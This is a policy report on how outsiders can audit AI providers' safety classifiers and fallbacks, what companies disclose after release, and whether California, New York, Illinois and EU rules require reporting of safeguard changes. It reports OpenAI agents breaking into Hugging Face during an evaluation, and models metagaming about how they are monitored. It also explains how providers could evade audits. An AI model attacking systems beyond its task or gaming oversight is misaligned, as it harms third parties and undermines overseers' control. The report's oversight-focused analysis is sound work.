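This test can detect changes outside the weights. Miao and colleagues kept the same model and altered its system prompt or settings. The test rejected GPT-6 Sol every time after large alterations, such as a new persona or an instruction to prefer certain options. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and passed at least 69% of audits after minor alterations. The auditor can't tell from these answers alone whether a mismatch comes from a different model, a new instruction or an added tool.

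The bigger difficulty in checking OpenAI or Anthropic directly is finding a trusted copy of the model to compare with the one being served. Their own APIs are the reference for checking other providers, and auditors have no independent version of a closed model. Monitoring from release day could show that the service had stayed stable since then, but it couldn't show that the system released that day was the one described in the system card.

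### Why a changed classifier is easy to miss

Safety classifiers are meant to leave ordinary requests alone, so ordinary test prompts rarely reveal changes to them. Suppose that a company adjusts a classifier and the change affects 1 in 2,000 ordinary prompts. An outsider has a battery of 500 randomly chosen prompts. The chance that none of them is affected is

*(1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 0.78*

An outsider using the 500-prompt battery would therefore miss the change about 78% of the time, even if they could recognise a single altered answer with certainty. Sending the same prompts again every day barely helps, because if the change affects none of them, repeating them won't reveal it.

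| Share of prompts affected | Chance that 500 prompts miss the change | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | practically zero | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 8% | about 600 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 78% | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 98% | about 60,000 |

These shares are realistic. Anthropic's two-stage classifier system greatly reduced refusals of harmless queries, but it changed the outcome for only about 1 in 300 harmless queries. A test set of 500 such queries would include one or two with a changed outcome on average, and an outsider could easily mistake one changed refusal for the model's ordinary randomness.

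Prompts close to the classifier's boundary reveal changes far better than other prompts do. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, a tester running a few dozen ordinary biology questions would probably have noticed within a day. But the tester would have to guess which subject to test. Measuring whether a classifier still catches harmful requests is harder, because sending many of them can trigger the stricter controls for higher-risk accounts.

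Fallbacks cause a similar problem for fingerprints. Miao and colleagues can estimate what share of requests a relay sends to a declared fallback model, and the typical error was under two percentage points in simulations with 500 answers per prompt. Their estimate assumes the share is the same for every kind of request. Fable's fallbacks depend on the content of the request, so a tester who asked it to pick a colour a thousand times would learn almost nothing about how often biologists get a different model.

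A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test and answer it from the old version. For this reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires prompts that look like ordinary traffic. That makes sense for catching a dishonest reseller, but the prompts that reveal most about a safety classifier are the ones that look suspicious. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that treating test prompts differently would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught doing so would damage a provider more than an undisclosed update would. This is plausible for a large developer with a reputation to protect, but less so for a small reseller.

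### Terms that restrict testing

Six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid or may forbid independent benchmarking. Cohere explicitly bans use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The company also has the highest transparency score of the nine, so a developer can publish a lot about its models and still restrict outside tests of them. Together AI, the host that discloses its precision settings, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

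The other five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses about competing products. Abraham and Bucknall count these as restrictions because companies could plausibly apply them to benchmarking. This may overstate the legal barrier for a university researcher who isn't building a rival model. Their main example is Anthropic cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, after which press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that companies enforce these clauses, but because OpenAI is a direct competitor, it doesn't show that they would do so against academics.

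Legal uncertainty can discourage research even without enforcement, so Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored OpenAI and xAI endpoints for months and published the results. But a public monitoring service would need access for years, and the company it was checking could end that access by closing the service's account.

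## What do companies disclose about controls after release?

Outsiders who can't test a control depend on what its owner publishes after launch. A notice is most useful if it gives the date of the change, the part that changed, the measured effect and some way to check it. Few notices include all of this, and most are about models rather than controls. On 24 November 2026, the eight latest documents on OpenAI's deployment safety page included three addenda to earlier cards and a monthly update for two models. Only one was a card for a control, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The others may well cover safeguards, as the Astra card does, but there is no obvious place to find out whether a classifier changed in October.

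### What the Astra change log records

OpenAI edited the GPT-6 Astra card six times in its first month:

| Date | Subject | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Alignment tests | Explains how the tests relate to training, and adds limitations |
| 9 September | "Metagaming" | New names and definitions, a chart removed, examples added |
| 22 September | HealthBench | Corrects Astra's scores after a misconfigured test |
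| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Adds an appendix on two more models |
| 22 September | Alignment tests | Points to results on updated versions of some tests |
| 29 September | dots | Adds an appendix on the always-on agents |

In the first entry, OpenAI changed no scores but explained which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. These additions change how much readers should conclude from the scores, and anyone who read the card only at launch would have missed them.

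The second entry, on metagaming, has a similar effect. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of attending only to the task. The revised text emphasizes more strongly that OpenAI measures only the metagaming a model writes out in its chain of thought. A low score could therefore mean that the model rarely metagames, or that it rarely writes such reasoning down.

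The HealthBench entry gives a date, a named test and a cause. It doesn't give the old scores, which would have added one line to the log, so a reader needs a saved copy of the card to find out whether the error made Astra look better, and by how much.

None of the six entries in the log reports a change to a classifier, a threshold, a routing rule or the terms of account enforcement. A copy of the card from 20 October, almost seven weeks after launch, still had the same six. OpenAI says in the card that it keeps monitoring after launch and adjusts its safeguards as appropriate, and it had expected to reduce the friction that Astra's cyber controls caused. It may have changed nothing worth recording in those weeks, but it seems more likely that OpenAI doesn't use the log for such changes, since every entry is about the document, its tests or the products it covers. Anthropic has used a card's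 log to report a safeguard change, recording in the Fable 5 card that a hidden safeguard had become an open fallback.

### An update reported 24 days later

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 27 October, gives scores for the updated model and for the 15 August version. A score of 1 means that no answer broke the rules.

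| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The mental health test covers conversations in which a user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Both tests were new, and OpenAI ran them on the August version only retrospectively. Until then, the GPT-5 card could not show that the default model failed almost three quarters of a set of hard mental health cases.

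The improvement is large, but its size is hard to interpret. Failures fell by about 90% on the mental health test and 95% on emotional reliance, but by less than half on the two self-harm tests. OpenAI's headline figure is a 65–80% reduction in undesirable responses. None of these four results falls in that range, so the figure presumably comes from a different measurement. As with the Astra tests, OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would do better on them than the old model.

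OpenAI also published results that got slightly worse. The extremism score fell a little, and the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

The addendum gives a date, two named versions and a measured effect, but the effect is harder to check. SimpleQA is public, but the mental health and reliance conversations come from OpenAI's own test sets, and an outsider would need access to both versions of the model to repeat the comparison. The baseline is also dated eight days later than the GPT-5 snapshot in the API, so an auditor would have to work out how the two are related. Because the addendum covers a change to the model, it doesn't show how OpenAI reports changes to the controls around the model.

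### A model card for a classifier

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, a post of 16 November 2026, introduced a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The older method, hash matching, compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, so it can't recognise a new image. A classifier estimates how likely an unfamiliar image is to show abuse. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, this one produces risk scores that help reviewers decide which images to examine first. Vetted organisations can use it for free.

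The model card that OpenAI (2026) published the same day has sections on offline and online evaluation, results by demographic group, known limitations, and how OpenAI chose the version it launched. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software, isn't neutral because it worked with OpenAI on the launch, but it had campaigned for such cards before this one existed.

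In the online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that its flags would be about twice as likely to be correct.

The last of these figures follows from the other two. Suppose that the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 showed abuse. The new one flags 520 and finds the same 200, so precision rises from 20% to 38%:

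*new precision ÷ old precision = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.9*

The 20% is invented, but the ratio would be the same for any starting precision up to 52%. Above that, the new tool's precision would have to exceed 100%. If the two tools really found the same number of abusive images, at least 48% of the old tool's flags must therefore have been false alarms. Outsiders could work this out only when the replacement arrived, although the old tool was already in use.

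The comparison does not establish recall, because both tools could have missed many of the same images. For its offline evaluation, OpenAI could use images with known labels. It trained and evaluated the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision can differ sharply between a labelled set and real traffic, which safety teams need to understand before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

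Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results to OpenAI, but each measured something different, so the figures can't be averaged or ranked. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules about bans. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is recall for one kind of image.

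### The detection gap

The most important result in the model card is a racial gap in detection. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the first group and 10–15% of the others, which made an abusive image tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as likely to go undetected.

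A single recall figure could easily have hidden this difference. If one image in ten were tagged as Black and recall for the rest were 88%, overall recall would still be about 85%. ROOST reports that the classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not yet tested it on video.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the gap would lead to unequal protection if the test images resemble real ones, but they caution that the tags use American racial categories, which don't measure how people look. No other developer of a CSAM classifier publishes a card, so nobody can tell whether the alternatives are better or worse. The researchers argue that OpenAI deserves credit for revealing the disparity and should now investigate its causes and demonstrate an improvement, which seems right. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, but the figures are OpenAI's own and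 are unflattering.

The gap also shows why companies hesitate to publish. The first company to release such numbers draws criticism while competitors with worse tools can stay silent, which ROOST calls a "tragedy of first movers". Legal limits add to the problem. Possessing the test images is a crime in most places, so an outside researcher can't assemble a set and repeat the evaluation. Approved organisations can still run the classifier on their own uploads and review the flags. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that much checking on the classifiers that guard Astra. ROOST has started independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and OpenAI's card calls for shared benchmarks.

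### How a control's card differs from a model's

A card for a language model describes its behaviour across many tasks, from health questions to hacking. A classifier makes one kind of decision, so its users mainly need to know its rates of false positives and false negatives at each threshold. They may have to choose the threshold themselves, and for that they would need to see the whole trade-off between precision and recall. A social network with fifty reviewers and a start-up with one could reasonably choose different thresholds for the same classifier.

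The card for a control also has to explain how the control recognises its target, because two classifiers for child abuse images could have the same overall recall but miss images of quite different children. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* contrasts a classifier trained on real abuse images, under legal supervision, with one that combines a nudity detector and an age estimator. The second design avoids handling illegal material but can miss an image in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

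By contrast, the safety metrics in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describe how a classifier behaves when used as a chatbot. OpenAI doesn't recommend that use, but anyone can download the model and try it, so OpenAI tested whether it would be safe. These are sensible tests of the model, but they don't measure how many harmful posts it would catch for a moderator.

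An earlier document, OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, names a dated version of the company's moderation classifier, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. It also reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version raised the score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show the error rates at any particular threshold.

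OpenAI offers all three of these classifiers to other organisations, which need documentation to run them well. The classifiers that screen ChatGPT's biology and cybersecurity traffic have no outside operators, and OpenAI reports on them in its model cards. This difference probably explains much of the pattern. It also means that the CSAM card, though good, doesn't record a change to ChatGPT. Its figures estimate how the new classifier would perform in place of the old one, but a reader would also need the date it took over. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* named a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, as the one that screened uploads alongside hash matching.

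The 16 November announcement also covered a new control in ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America, when the system flags an attempt to find abusive material, it removes the conversation, shows a warning and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI disclosed the penalties quite precisely, but the warnings were too new for their effect to have been measured. Only a later report could show whether they discourage people or just send them to another service.

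### Periodic reports

Regular reports could supply such follow-up, but most of them count actions. OpenAI's child-safety report for January to June 2025 gives the total number of reports the company sent to NCMEC. OpenAI warns that this total includes supplementary reports and that several reports may concern the same user or content. The total therefore doesn't show how many offenders or images were involved.

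A major change in a control may also not show up in these totals. If OpenAI had swapped its old image classifier for the new one halfway through a reporting period, flags would have dropped by almost half. But the number of reports would have stayed about the same if reviewers confirm each image before reporting it. Conversely, ROOST points out that reports may rise as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse doesn't. Anthropic's half-yearly figures for banned accounts and appeals have the same weakness.

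Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to what an outsider needs. Each one has a heading for changed mitigations, so the company has to address whether anything has changed, and readers can compare one edition with the next. But a threshold can change in an afternoon and the reports come out every few months, so readers may not learn of a change for months. They also still have to trust Anthropic's description.

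Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* provides an outside comparison of Google and Meta, along with Microsoft and Mistral AI, from April 2024 to April 2025. A common report makes it harder for each company to choose topics that favour it, though classifiers can change a lot in a year.

AI companies could borrow a measure from Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Report, which covers Facebook and Instagram. For some kinds of content, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to material that breaks its rules. The estimate comes from a sample of what people saw, so unlike a total of bans or blocks, it includes violations that every filter missed. The method works best for common problems like harassment, since rare harms would require a very large sample.

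The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found that disclosure had worsened overall, with the average score falling from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The researchers had added new questions and companies, so the fall doesn't mean that each company published less than before. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in between. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their main models after deployment and what effects that has. The low marks for information after deployment are consistent with the gaps in the change logs and enforcement totals.

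### The Hugging Face incident

Companies often publish more about a control after it has failed. Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors' chats included which control was off (the biology classifiers), when it was off, and how many people and exchanges were affected. No routine notice about an Anthropic classifier has included all of that. Staff have to reconstruct the history when they investigate a failure, and the company can then publish their account.

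OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face is the largest example. Its agents broke in between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report in August.

The OpenAI card for Astra, which appeared about a week later, lists controls that the company tightened for its own development work. They include stricter isolation, encryption of saved model versions, monitoring of all work with tools, and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. The card gives few separate dates or measured effects for these controls, so a reader can't tell which of them would have made the difference in July.

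OpenAI also says, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. This implies that the agents weren't running under those safeguards during the evaluation. The claim may be true, and it matters to customers because it suggests that the same model was better contained in the products they used. But OpenAI's controls vary by product and account, so the claim should name a specific configuration, including the classifier versions and thresholds in force in July. OpenAI should also have fixed these settings before the test, since anyone can find a threshold that catches an attack they have already seen.

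The simplest way to test the safeguards is to replay the agents' recorded messages and actions through them and note where the first block occurs. A block shows that the safeguards would have interrupted the recorded attack, but not what the agents would have done next. They might have reworded the request or handed the task to another agent. To learn that, OpenAI would have to rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment, with the safeguards on and the agents free to adapt, and report how many runs ended in a break-in.

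The number of agents makes "prevented" a demanding word. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, found that about 700 took part. If safeguards stopped each agent independently with a probability of 99%, the chance of stopping all 700 would be

*0.99^700 ≈ 0.001*

Even at 99.9% per agent, the chance would be only about one half. The agents weren't really independent, since they were exchanging messages, and a single alarm could have led staff to shut down the whole evaluation. So the claim depends heavily on whether a block stops one request, one agent or the entire run. It also depends on when the block happens. Fable 5 had usually done some work before its cyber safeguards flagged it, and a block can't prevent an intrusion if the agent has already entered somebody's server.

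OpenAI could let others test the claim by publishing the configuration, the number of recorded trajectories it replayed, the share it blocked, and the stage of the attack at which it blocked each one. It would also need to report how often the same settings interrupt legitimate security work. The raw transcripts may contain working exploits and details of Hugging Face's systems, which would be a good reason to keep them private, but OpenAI could still publish the counts and describe the test.

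## Do laws require companies to report changes to safeguards?

None of the three American state laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and Illinois, clearly requires a company to tell anyone when it retrains the classifier that blocks misuse of its model but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic made essentially this kind of change in August 2026, when it rebuilt Fable 5's biology classifier. A company that follows the European Union's code of practice must keep a record of such a change, and must inform a regulator if the change seriously weakens its argument that the model is safe enough. The public has no clear right to know about the change in those states or in the EU.

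It also matters whether the change improves or weakens the safeguard. A new classifier might catch as much misuse as the old one while blocking less harmless work, or it might miss more misuse, as in the earlier invented example where recall fell from 95% to 90%.

### What counts as a "substantially modified" model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It applies to frontier developers, which train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

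SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer sets much of the standard itself. The developer must publish a framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks, and explain there how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

The law's other definitions suggest that a retrained classifier doesn't count. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including any used for later fine-tuning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A classifier that runs beside the model doesn't add to that computing power or modify the model. The classifier isn't a new frontier model either. Most classifiers are far too small, and even a monitor built from a large language model does one narrow job, while the law covers models "designed for generality of output".

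A decent argument against the narrow reading is that it would let a company switch off every classifier around a dangerous model without publishing a new transparency report, because the weights would be the same. Users would get a very different product, much as Mythos differs from Fable despite having the same weights. A court might decide that removing all the safeguards creates a substantially modified version. That would be much harder to argue about one retrained classifier, so California law most likely doesn't require the company in the test case to report the change.

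New York and Illinois use the same trigger. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both this act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, leave "substantially modified" undefined and require large developers to explain how they apply the term. New York requires the explanation "in detail", which may make it harder for companies to be vague.

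New York could also settle the question by regulation. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office might be able to specify that certain safeguard changes count. New York State Senate bill *S10456* (2026), from Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks, which could limit companies' ability to write the rules in their own favour.

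Large developers in New York also have to file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever there is "a material change" to the information in it. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, which a new classifier doesn't change. The RAISE Act lets the office require other information in the statement, so it could ask about safeguards. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

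Companies that only host other developers' models are outside these rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York law this way, and California's definition of a frontier developer is almost identical. Azure, for example, puts a filter around GPT-5, which another company developed. If a cloud company retrains a filter like this, it probably doesn't have to report the change to the state, even though its customers may get different answers.

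### When a company's own framework creates a duty

A company may also have to report a change because it conflicts with the company's published framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks. If a company commits in its framework to screening all customer traffic for biological misuse, exempting one product breaks that commitment unless the company changes the framework first. The law also requires developers to publish any "material modification" of the framework within 30 days, with a justification. New York and Illinois have the same rule, and none of the three laws defines "material" for this purpose.

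Ordinary retraining is unlikely to trigger this duty. A framework usually describes the kind of safeguard a company will use, and a new version of the same classifier still fits the description. The duty is stronger if the framework is specific. If a company had promised to keep recall above 95% on a named test set, the fall to 90% would leave it either in breach or having to change the promise publicly. Companies therefore have a reason to make vague promises, which are much harder to break. In California, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

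The rule against false statements could matter more. All three laws forbid a "materially false or misleading statement" about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company reports that its classifier has 95% recall, lets recall fall to 90%, and keeps using the old figure in its marketing, that might well be misleading. A violation seems unlikely if the company only leaves an old system card online with the test date clearly marked. So the rule may stop a company from making outdated claims about its current safeguards, but it doesn't require the company to announce that they have changed.

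### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter on how to meet those duties. Its chairs describe the Code as voluntary in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act another way, and a signatory's adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence that it has complied with the Act.

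The Code fits the test case better than the state laws do. It lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation, and its glossary treats versions with different mitigations as versions of the same model. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance rules apply mainly to a model's weights, and that words such as "material" and "substantial" in these rules leave unclear when a company must disclose a change. The criticism about weights is right about the state laws but too strong for the Code, while the criticism about unclear wording applies to both.

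Before putting a model on the market, a signatory gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company justifies its view that the risks are acceptable, describes all its safety mitigations, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined".

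The Code's five examples of such grounds include changes in the model's capabilities or use, serious incidents, and new evidence that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A weaker safeguard alone is not among them, but a separate rule on when to reassess the company's whole framework mentions mitigations that have become "materially less effective". A serious drop in the classifier's recall could therefore require a framework assessment, and also a Model Report update if the safety justification depended on that classifier.

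Whether a change to a safeguard requires an update depends largely on the conditions the company listed in its Model Report. If the company wrote that the risk would stop being acceptable when recall fell below 95%, a classifier with 90% recall would clearly require an update. If it wrote only that its safeguards must remain effective, it could argue that 90% is still good enough.

When a deliberate change requires the company to update its report, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

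This rule is demanding for a company that wants to weaken an important classifier. An improvement normally wouldn't trigger it, so a company could still fix a new jailbreak immediately. The distinction is sensible, but the company itself first judges which kind of change it has made. If the Code's rules governed Anthropic's August change, Anthropic could reasonably have concluded from its own tests that no update was necessary.

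A signatory also has to send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models. The update must describe the current mitigations and include a dated changelog, so the AI Office could learn of a classifier change this way even if it wasn't urgent. But the company can skip the update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" haven't changed. A new classifier doesn't change what the weights can do, but it might change the model's affordances (what the setup around it makes possible), since the Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The wording leaves unclear whether a weaker classifier counts as a change in affordances.

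The clearest duty in the test case is to keep records. Signatories must maintain an up-to-date, detailed description of their safety mitigations and keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. A company that retrains its classifier should therefore update the description. The AI Office can ask for the documentation at any time, but it may never do so, and the company doesn't have to send it unprompted.

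The public gets less information. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their Model Reports and updates only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies can remove details that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no separate deadline for these summaries and requires only "high-level descriptions" of the mitigations, so a reader might learn that a biology classifier exists but not that it changed in August.

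### Failures and incidents

A safeguard change can go unreported until something goes wrong, and the definition of an incident then becomes important. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same four categories of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
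- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A broken classifier is not by itself a reportable incident under any of the state laws. If nobody was harmed while the biology filters were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the company wouldn't have to report that failure as an incident.

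An earlier version of the RAISE Act might have covered the test case. The National Law Review lists "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" among that version's reportable incidents. The legislature later repealed and replaced the article, dropping this category while bringing the law closer to California's. Even the old wording would have covered a failure but not a routine retraining.

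The EU Code is broader here as well, because its grounds for updating a Model Report include near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The contractor failure may qualify. If it does, the company would have to send the AI Office an updated report, but not necessarily a separate incident report.

The deadlines also differ. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. All three cut this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code sets its deadlines by type of harm:

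| Serious incident under the Code | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. It is less clear whether it was a critical safety incident under California law. Nobody died, and the classification would depend partly on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that fit the fourth category.

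The Code also requires more detail about safeguards than the state laws do. The state laws require little more than a date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. The Code requires a root-cause analysis that covers failed or circumvented mitigations, but the company can leave it out of the first report and has until 60 days after the incident is resolved to submit it. If a retrained classifier let an attack through, the regulator should learn of it from this analysis.

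Most of this information stays confidential. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public gets yearly summaries of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Large developers also send the states summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default. These summaries might mention a change to an internal monitor, but they are also exempt from public disclosure.

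### What the Illinois audit adds

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

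The audit could expose a safeguard change that would stay hidden under the other rules. The Illinois law gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. If a company promises in its framework to test every new classifier before release, the auditor could ask for the test results and find that one version was released untested. The audit report would have to describe this if it amounted to a "material deviation", another term that the law doesn't define.

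But the auditor checks compliance, and a company can comply fully with a framework that contains little about classifiers. The report must also assess the company's "internal controls". This phrase seems to refer mainly to management procedures rather than to classifiers and monitors, because the law's only example is how the company appoints and empowers senior staff.

The company has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the auditor reported every December, the public might first hear about a January change almost a year later. The company could also redact the details to protect trade secrets or security. New York may adopt something similar, since a second State Senate bill from Gounardes would add outside verification of compliance with frameworks.

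State penalties for failing to comply are modest for companies of this size. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A policy brief from the software distributor Carahsoft gives the same limits for Illinois.

### The test case under each rule

The answers below assume that the company retrains a misuse classifier, changes nothing else, and causes no incident. "Interpretation" marks an answer that the legal text doesn't settle directly.

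| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Must the company report the new classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: Model Report update | Safety justification "materially undermined" | AI Office | Before a deliberate change goes live; access within 5 business days of approval | Only if the new version is weak enough to undermine the justification (interpretation) |
| EU Code: regular update | Six months, for the most capable models | AI Office | At least every six months | Yes when an update is due, but the company may be exempt if only the classifier changed (interpretation) |
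| EU Code: records | Duty to "keep up-to-date" a description of mitigations | AI Office, on request | None stated | It must record the change, but must share it only if asked |
| EU Code: public summary | Publication "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks" | Public | None stated | Probably not (interpretation) |
| California, New York and Illinois: transparency report | "Substantially modified version" | Public | Before or at deployment | Probably not, unless the company's framework counts it (interpretation) |
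| California, New York and Illinois: framework change | "Material modification" | Public | 30 days | Only if the company has to change its framework (interpretation) |
| California: incident report | "Critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | No |
| New York and Illinois: incident report | "Critical safety incident" | State agency, and the attorney general in Illinois, in confidence | 72 hours, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | No |
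| Illinois: annual audit, from 2028 | One audit a year | Auditor; then the public, the state agency and the attorney general, with redactions | 30 days after the company receives the report | Not directly, though the auditor may find and report it (interpretation) |

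## What would a company have to publish for its controls to be checkable?

An outsider checking a company's controls has to establish which configuration was running, what changed in it and when, whether each control still catches what it should, and how much traffic it covers. One published item could answer each of these questions:

| What the outsider must establish | Item that answers it | Problem if it is missing |
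|---|---|---|
| Which configuration was running | A configuration identifier returned with each response | A tester can't tell which system produced an answer |
| What changed, and when | A dated log of changes to each component | Two identifiers differ and nobody outside knows why |
| Whether the control still works | Recall and false positive rate on a fixed, sealed test set, before and after each change | A fall in flags could mean better accuracy or more missed harm |
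| How much traffic it covers | The share of traffic monitored, with exemptions | An excellent classifier could be off for a whole product |

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires social media companies and other online services to publish something similar. They must report on their content moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms must do so twice a year. The European Commission says these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). This is a useful precedent because people try to evade automated moderation too, but a yearly error rate can't show the effect of a particular change.

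### An identifier with every response

The identifier would be a short code for the full configuration that produced an answer, including the model snapshot, the system prompt, the routing rules, and each classifier with its threshold. A public page would list the component versions for each code. If a company rolled out a new classifier to 5% of users first, two codes would be in use at once. If a request fell back to a weaker model, the response would include the code for that model's configuration.

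Abraham and Bucknall found that no provider in their sample disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request. Anthropic has since started to disclose some of this information by returning the category of the classifier that blocked a Fable 5 request.

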